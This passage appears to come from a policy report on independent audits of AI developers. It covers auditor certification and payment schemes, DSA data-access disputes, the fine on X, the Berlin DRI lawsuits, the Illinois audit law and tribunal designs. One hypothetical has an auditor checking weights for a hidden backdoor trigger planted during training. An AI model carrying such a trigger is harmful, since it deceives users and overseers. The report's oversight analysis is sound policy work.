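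Raji and colleagues wanted certification to be open to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics, a wider group than most later schemes would admit. A journalist approved by the board could examine a system even if its developer would not have hired them. The board could withdraw the credentials of anyone who sold a company's information to a competitor or ignored the security rules. Auditors would register their reports in a database, with summaries open to the public or to vetted applicants.

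Brundage and colleagues revived the idea in January 2026, favouring a publicly backed nonprofit board that would act as an "auditor of auditors". The government would give final approval to its standards. The board would mainly supervise the firms that developers hire, so it would do less for uninvited critics. Brundage and colleagues called for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but did not make one a condition of creating the board. They also wanted AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of audit quality, which could begin without a new law.

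No American state has created such a board. California dropped its proposed standards commission and will rely mostly on complaints about auditors, but a developer is unlikely to complain about an auditor who gave it a flattering report.

### Four ways to appoint and pay

A government that wanted to reduce developers' influence over their auditors could choose among four broad arrangements.

| Arrangement | Problem it solves | Problem it creates |
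|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | Finds an auditor quickly, with skills that suit the company | The auditor's income depends on the company's goodwill |
| Company chooses from an approved list | Keeps out firms that fail a basic test | The company can pick the most lenient firm on the list |
| Random assignment | A kind report no longer helps to win the next contract | The draw may produce a poor match, and the pool is small |
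| Public body funded by a levy | No company can cut off the auditor's income | The government can cut the budget or replace the leaders |

Letting companies choose their own auditors is the easiest system to start with, and Illinois and the EU have both adopted it. It is most defensible when outsiders can check the main findings themselves or a strong inspector repeats some of the work. Most frontier AI audits do not yet meet either condition.

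An approved list can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does little to stop competent ones from misreporting so that they are hired again. The old scheme in Gujarat used such a list. Every auditor had a certificate from the regulator, but auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

Random assignment prevents a company from choosing its own auditor. The draw could include only auditors with the right skills and no conflict of interest, and the auditor selected could serve for three years. The company could still offer the auditor a bribe or a future job, so auditors' work would also need inspection. Flat fees make inspection necessary too, because an auditor who is paid the same for any report profits most by doing as little work as possible.

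A levy-funded body could employ its own examiners, as government inspectorates of nursing homes do, or pay private firms. Its own staff would have no clients to please, but a government pay scale might not attract people who could work at Anthropic. Private firms could offer better salaries, and their income still wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill because the fund would pay them.

The fund would cost little by the industry's standards. Suppose ten developers each need a $1 million audit, and a second team repeats a fifth of each audit for $200,000. The fund would need $12 million a year, plus administration, compared with $306 million for the accounting board. If developers paid in proportion to revenue, one with 0.5% of their combined revenue would pay $60,000 instead of $1 million for its own audit. This would also ease the worry that audit rules favour the biggest laboratories.

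The most promising arrangement for frontier AI is to draw auditors at random from a qualified list, pay them a flat fee from a levy, and have a separate team recheck their work. A similar arrangement worked in Gujarat, but nobody has tried it on an AI developer. The legislature should set the levy for several years at a time, because the accounting board's levy fell by 18.4% in one year under new political leadership. Developers would also need a right to object to the auditor they draw, for instance because it works for a rival. Someone other than the developer would have to rule on each objection, because developers could otherwise reject strict auditors until they drew a lenient one.

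## How disputes over eligibility and access are decided

A developer may object to the auditor it is assigned, and an auditor may complain that the developer is withholding files. Disputes can also involve researchers and regulators. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a detailed procedure for companies that object to sharing data but offers much less to researchers who are rejected. Illinois gives auditors almost no recourse if they can't get the documents an audit needs.

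| Dispute | Who decides | On what test | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher contests a refusal under the DSA | A national court, or the Digital Services Coordinator if the researcher applies again | In court, usually whether the coordinator acted lawfully; on a new application, the seven conditions for vetted researchers | No fixed limit in court; 80 working days for a new application, which the coordinator can extend |
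| A company says it can't share the data, or can't do so safely | The coordinator in the company's country, then possibly a court | Whether the company lacks the data, or sharing it would create significant vulnerabilities | 15 days to object, then 15 days for a decision |
| An Illinois auditor says a developer is withholding material | Nobody, unless the attorney general sues | Whether the audit reasonably needs the material | No limit |
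| Someone accuses a vetted researcher of misuse | The coordinator that approved the researcher | Whether the researcher still meets the conditions | No limit, but the researcher can respond first |

In developers' own programmes, the company makes the first decision and usually the last one too.

### When a company objects to a data order

Suppose the Irish coordinator approves the Portuguese team that wants to study election questions on ChatGPT, and sends OpenAI a reasoned request, the formal order to supply the data. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), OpenAI has 15 days to file an amendment request, asking the coordinator to change the order. It can argue only that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly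 trade secrets.

OpenAI also has to propose an alternative, which could be another way of giving access or different data that would still serve the purpose of the request. A company that refuses without proposing one has not made a valid amendment request.

If OpenAI says it doesn't have the data, the coordinator must consider whether the company has supported this claim and whether the problem is permanent. The European Commission's regulation on the procedure mentions data that does not exist and technical obstacles such as encryption. If OpenAI had deleted the conversations, the team would have to study something else, but if its engineers needed a month to restore them from an archive, a later delivery date would solve the problem.

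An objection about security or secrets takes more judgment. The coordinator must weigh whether the company has shown that the vulnerabilities exist and are significant, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the safeguards in the order already reduce the risk. For example, if OpenAI warned that the conversations reveal users' political opinions, the coordinator could answer that the team will read them only in a secure processing environment. Commercial interests can justify stricter security, but they do not automatically justify a refusal.

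The coordinator has 15 days to decide. It must tell the lead researcher that the company has objected, and it can ask either side for more information. The deadline stays the same even if nobody answers, so a company gains no time by ignoring questions. However, the regulation does not entitle the researchers to see the company's arguments or reply to them, even though the researchers may be the only people who know whether OpenAI's proposed alternative would ruin the study.

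Before ruling, the coordinator can consult independent experts, as it can when assessing an application. Consulting them does not extend the 15-day limit, so a coordinator that receives a technical claim about ChatGPT's security will need experts who can start almost immediately. The coordinator records their opinion in an information system that regulators share, where other coordinators with a similar problem can look it up.

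If OpenAI disagrees with the decision, it has five working days to ask the coordinator to enter mediation, in which a neutral person tries to help both sides agree. OpenAI must identify the parts of the decision it disputes and pay all the costs. The coordinator can decline. If it accepts, the two sides must choose a mediator and begin within 20 working days of OpenAI's request, and the mediation can last no more than 40 working days. Either side can end it early, and the mediator can end it if somebody is not negotiating in good faith.

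If the two sides reach an agreement in mediation, the coordinator takes it into account and changes the reasoned request where appropriate. If they don't, the coordinator's last decision stands. The coordinator therefore doesn't have to concede anything in mediation, and either side can go to court before, during or after it.

Only the company can ask for mediation. The coordinator must tell the lead researcher about it but can choose whether to invite them. Inviting them every time would be wise, because a mediator might otherwise regard 2,400 conversations as a fair compromise between 9,600 and none, without knowing that the smaller sample would raise the study's margin of error from one percentage point to two.

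### Almost eight months

If the Portuguese team applied on 18 January 2027 and everyone used all the time allowed, the dates would be as follows, ignoring public holidays.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator issues the reasoned request | 80 working days | 10 May |
| OpenAI files an amendment request | 15 days | 25 May |
| Coordinator rules on it | 15 days | 9 June |
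| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days | 16 June |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days | 14 July |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 8 September |

The process takes 233 days, and the company's objections account for 121 of them. The coordinator could save 12 weeks by declining mediation in June, but it might be tempted to agree to mediation because a lawsuit would probably take longer.

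The regulation does not specify whether OpenAI could withhold the data during mediation. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision becomes the basis for further steps, which suggests that all parties would wait until mediation ends. The first stage could also take longer than the table shows, because the regulation sets no limit on extensions of the 80 working days. Coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, so the later stages were still untested.

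### When the coordinator refuses the researcher

A rejected applicant is entitled to reasons, but the regulation provides no appeal or mediation. They can apply again, which restarts the 80 working days, or challenge the decision under the administrative law of the coordinator's country.

For most large platforms that country is Ireland, where the usual route would be judicial review. A judge would examine whether the regulator had acted lawfully, and would not normally decide whether the project deserved the data. If the researchers won, the regulator would probably have to reconsider the application, and could refuse it again for better reasons. For applicants like the Dutch team, submitting a corrected application would be far cheaper than going to court.

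Treating companies and researchers differently is somewhat justified. A company must obey a reasoned request or risk a fine, while a refused researcher loses only the opportunity to do a study and can apply again. But a mistaken refusal can end a project if the grant runs out or the event it was meant to study passes. A short review by a second coordinator, perhaps the one in the researcher's own country, which has often already assessed the application, would catch obvious mistakes without a lawsuit.

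### Ending a researcher's access

Suppose OpenAI tells the Irish regulator that one of the Portuguese researchers has been photographing voters' questions on the screen of the secure environment. Under the DSA, the coordinator that approved the researcher decides whether to end their access. It can investigate on its own initiative or in response to information from others, including the company.

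The decision depends on whether the researcher still meets the conditions for vetted status. A researcher would fail them by handling the data carelessly or leaving the university for a job at Google, but not by publishing an article that embarrasses OpenAI. This standard protects researchers better than the terms of the developers' own programmes, which often let the company withdraw access at its sole discretion.

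Before ending the access, the coordinator must let the researcher respond to its findings and its intention to act on them. The researcher might show that the photographs were of a chart containing no personal data. If the coordinator is not persuaded, it issues a decision and informs the company.

The Act sets no deadline for the investigation and does not specify whether the coordinator can suspend access while it continues. If the accusation is true, the researcher could copy thousands more conversations in the meantime, but a long suspension could wreck the project even if the accusation is false. A fair rule would allow an immediate suspension of perhaps ten working days, after which the coordinator would have to restore access or explain the delay. The other two members of the team should be able to keep working, because each researcher has to meet the conditions individually.

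### The fine on X

If a company ignores a reasoned request, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has not yet had to do so, but it has punished X for breaching the simpler duty to share public data.

That case took a long time. The DSA began to apply to X in August 2023, and the European Commission opened proceedings that December. It announced preliminary findings in July 2024. Its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) came more than two years after the duty began. The 2024 European Parliament elections, an obvious subject for research, took place in between.

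Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, attribute €40 million of X's €120 million fine to researchers' access. The rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate database of advertisements. They report that X had no defined process for assessing applications during the first five months and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. The company mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. It sometimes asked applicants for more information on one point and then refused them on another.

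X had also rejected people for not being in the EU or not having an institutional affiliation, although the rules on public data require neither. X's concerns about confidentiality were hard to believe because it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

X argued that the law was new and vague and that the Commission had given no guidance. The Commission answered that the law's novelty might reduce a fine but could not rule one out, and that X had almost two decades of experience in giving researchers data. X also relied on its own audit report, but the Commission replied that it did not have to accept an auditor's conclusions at face value. A favourable audit may likewise not settle an AI developer's dispute with a regulator.

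The Commission gave X 90 working days to produce a plan to fix the problems, and accepted one in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised faster screening, free access and new terms that do not forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data (collecting it automatically from the website). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission clarified several points in response and accepted it.

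Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, doubt that easier admission will be enough. X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining the phrase. They compared what Instagram users saw during two elections with what the platform's official research tool offered, and found that a minimum follower count excluded 49.35% of the posts. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information the website sends to a user's browser. A platform could therefore approve every applicant and still give them poor data. They also note that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of DSA audits, so the choice of auditor for the plan matters.

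X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in the case. The department accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies that have no presence or operations in its jurisdiction. The decision is addressed to X's European company, two parent companies and Elon Musk personally, and the objection probably concerns the parent companies and Musk. The Commission said it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine.

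Going to court can also delay compliance. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, Amazon won an interim order postponing its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the EU's highest court later overturned the order. A company facing a reasoned request could try something similar, and a few months' delay might be worth more to it than winning the case.

### Researchers who sued in Berlin

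Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies political debate, tried a faster route by suing X directly. It wanted public data on posts about Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025, such as how many people the posts reached. X had rejected its first application in November 2024. In a court document that DRI translated, the claimants say they sent X a legal letter on 29 January with a deadline of 3 February. They sued on 4 February. Euronews (2025) reported that the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide the data less than 72 hours later.

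DRI lost its earlier victory in May, when the court heard both sides and rejected the request as not urgent enough. The court rejected it because DRI had waited too long to sue, not because the election was long over. German judges generally expect applicants for urgent orders to act within one or two months of learning of the problem, and DRI had sued 68 days after X's first refusal. Researchers who spend that time exchanging emails with a platform can lose the right to a quick decision.

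DRI did win on the question of where researchers can sue. A company based in Ireland can normally insist that people sue it there, but an EU rule on civil wrongs lets a claimant sue where the harm occurs. *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the EU* (2025), by GFF, the German civil rights group that supported the case, translates the court's reasoning. The judges treated X's refusal as a possible civil wrong and placed the harm in Berlin, where the researchers could not do their work.

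DRI tried again before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, and this time it set X strict deadlines. X refused, and a different judge at the same court decided that the court had no jurisdiction after all. DRI appealed, and on 17 February, almost eight weeks before the vote, the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give DRI access through an API until 30 June, with no limit on queries. The order took effect immediately, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026).

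*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the court held that the DSA gives researchers their own right to public data, so they need not wait for the Commission to act. X argued that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims, and it criticised DRI's data protection measures without identifying what was wrong with them. The judges rejected all three objections. Alvarado Rincón and her co-authors work for the two organisations that brought the case and naturally emphasise its importance, but they acknowledge that other German courts are free to disagree.

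*Data access under the DSA*, by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, describes the judgment as final. Peers points out that the EU's own courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA against companies.

The ruling covers only public data, so it has limited use for anyone studying ChatGPT. If OpenAI ignored a reasoned request for users' conversations, the approved researchers might ask a Berlin court to order compliance. Their argument would be stronger than DRI's in one respect, because a regulator would already have checked their application. But no court has ruled on such a claim, and OpenAI would probably argue that only the Commission can enforce the request.

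### An Illinois auditor who can't get the files

The Illinois audit law (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026) entitles an auditor to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but provides no quick way to enforce this. It sets no deadline for answering a request for documents and gives no official the power to rule on a refusal. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the law creates no private right of action, so an auditor can't sue a developer for breaking it.

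Refusing to give an auditor material is not on the list of punishable failures either. The closest entry is failing to have an independent audit performed as the law requires. The attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary documents does not meet that requirement. A court might agree, but probably long after the auditor had to sign the report.

Legislators created a quicker penalty for developers that fail to file their yearly disclosure statement. The state emergency management agency can hold a hearing and fine them $1,000 a day. Legislators could easily extend this power to cover withheld audit material, but a company with revenue above $500 million might choose to pay $1,000 a day to keep an embarrassing file private, so an order to produce the file would be more useful.

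An auditor could still describe the gap in the report, refuse to sign, or complain to the attorney general. Any auditor's notes that reached the state would be exempt from public records requests, so a complaint would not have to expose the developer's secrets. The engagement letter should expressly permit such complaints, as it should warnings of urgent danger.

The letter can also provide a quicker remedy, because the law leaves other legal remedies in place. It could require the developer to answer each request within two working days, and it could name an arbitrator to rule on any refusal within five. A developer does not have to accept these terms, but an auditor with other clients can decline to work without them. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so there is still time to agree on standard terms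 or amend the law before the first audits.

The EU gives auditors a stronger right of access. The DSA requires companies to give them access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. An auditor who could not examine something must explain why in the report. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines, but the Act has no fast procedure for an auditor who needs a document urgently.

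### Four designs for a tribunal

No specialist tribunal decides disputes over access to AI models. A legislature could assign these disputes to a regulator, a private arbitrator, a standing panel of experts or a court.

| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Days if it has staff ready, otherwise months | Good, but the company may fear that its disclosures will lead to a fine | Depends on recruitment | Independent of the company, but may be defending its own order |
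| Arbitrator | Days, if the contract provides for it | Very good | The parties can choose a specialist | At risk if the developer brings most of the cases |
| Expert panel | Days, if the members are on call | Good if the group is small and vetted | Best | Difficult in a small field |
| Court | Days for an urgent order, months or years for a full case | Possible, but judges usually prefer open hearings | Usually low | Best |

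To compare them, suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March its auditor asks for a copy of the weights to check whether someone planted a hidden trigger during training. The developer refuses on security grounds.

A regulator following the DSA's time limits would be too slow. The developer could take until 16 March to object and the regulator until 31 March to rule, when customers would already have been using the model for more than two weeks. A regulator that could postpone the release would have less need to hurry, and the developer would have a strong reason to cooperate. But every mistaken postponement would cost the developer sales, so officials might hesitate to use the power.

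An arbitrator could decide in time. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm, for example, gives an emergency arbitrator five days. The hearing would be private, and the parties could appoint someone who understood both model security and audits. But arbitration depends on a contract, so it would not help a researcher whom the developer had not invited. Other auditors also could not learn from a secret ruling. Arbitrators would have an incentive to favor developers, as auditors do, because a developer with ten audits a year could give them more work than an auditor with one.

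An expert panel would be most likely to ask whether the auditor needs a copy of the weights. On 4 March it could order the developer to run the auditor's software on the developer's servers instead, which would leave more than a week for the work. It could also recognise a sham offer, such as access to a server too slow to finish before the release. The panel's weakness is that so few specialists have no ties to a developer or a rival audit firm. It would need enough candidates, perhaps including security engineers from banking or defence, to replace anyone with a conflict of interest at short notice.

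A court would have the clearest authority over a developer that refused to cooperate. The first Berlin case shows that a judge can act within three days, but also the danger of ruling before hearing both sides. The court there could reverse its order later, but no court could undo the theft of a model's weights, so a careful judge would be reluctant to order their release after a hurried hearing. The auditor would probably lose the urgent application, even with a good case, and the full trial would come long after 15 March.

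The best design for this dispute is an expert panel that rules within five working days, with a court available afterwards. The panel could borrow its test from the DSA and ask whether the developer has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether safeguards could reduce it. It could also adopt the rule that whoever objects to one form of access must propose another. That rule would have required the developer, on the first day of this dispute, to offer access on its own servers or explain why even they were unsafe.

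The panel's rulings would need to be enforceable. A law could let the regulator postpone the release if the developer ignored an order, or at least require the developer to announce that it had ignored it. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order during an appeal, but only if obeying it would cause irreversible harm. An order to hand over a copy of the weights would meet that test, but an order to allow a supervised session on the developer's own machines almost certainly would not.
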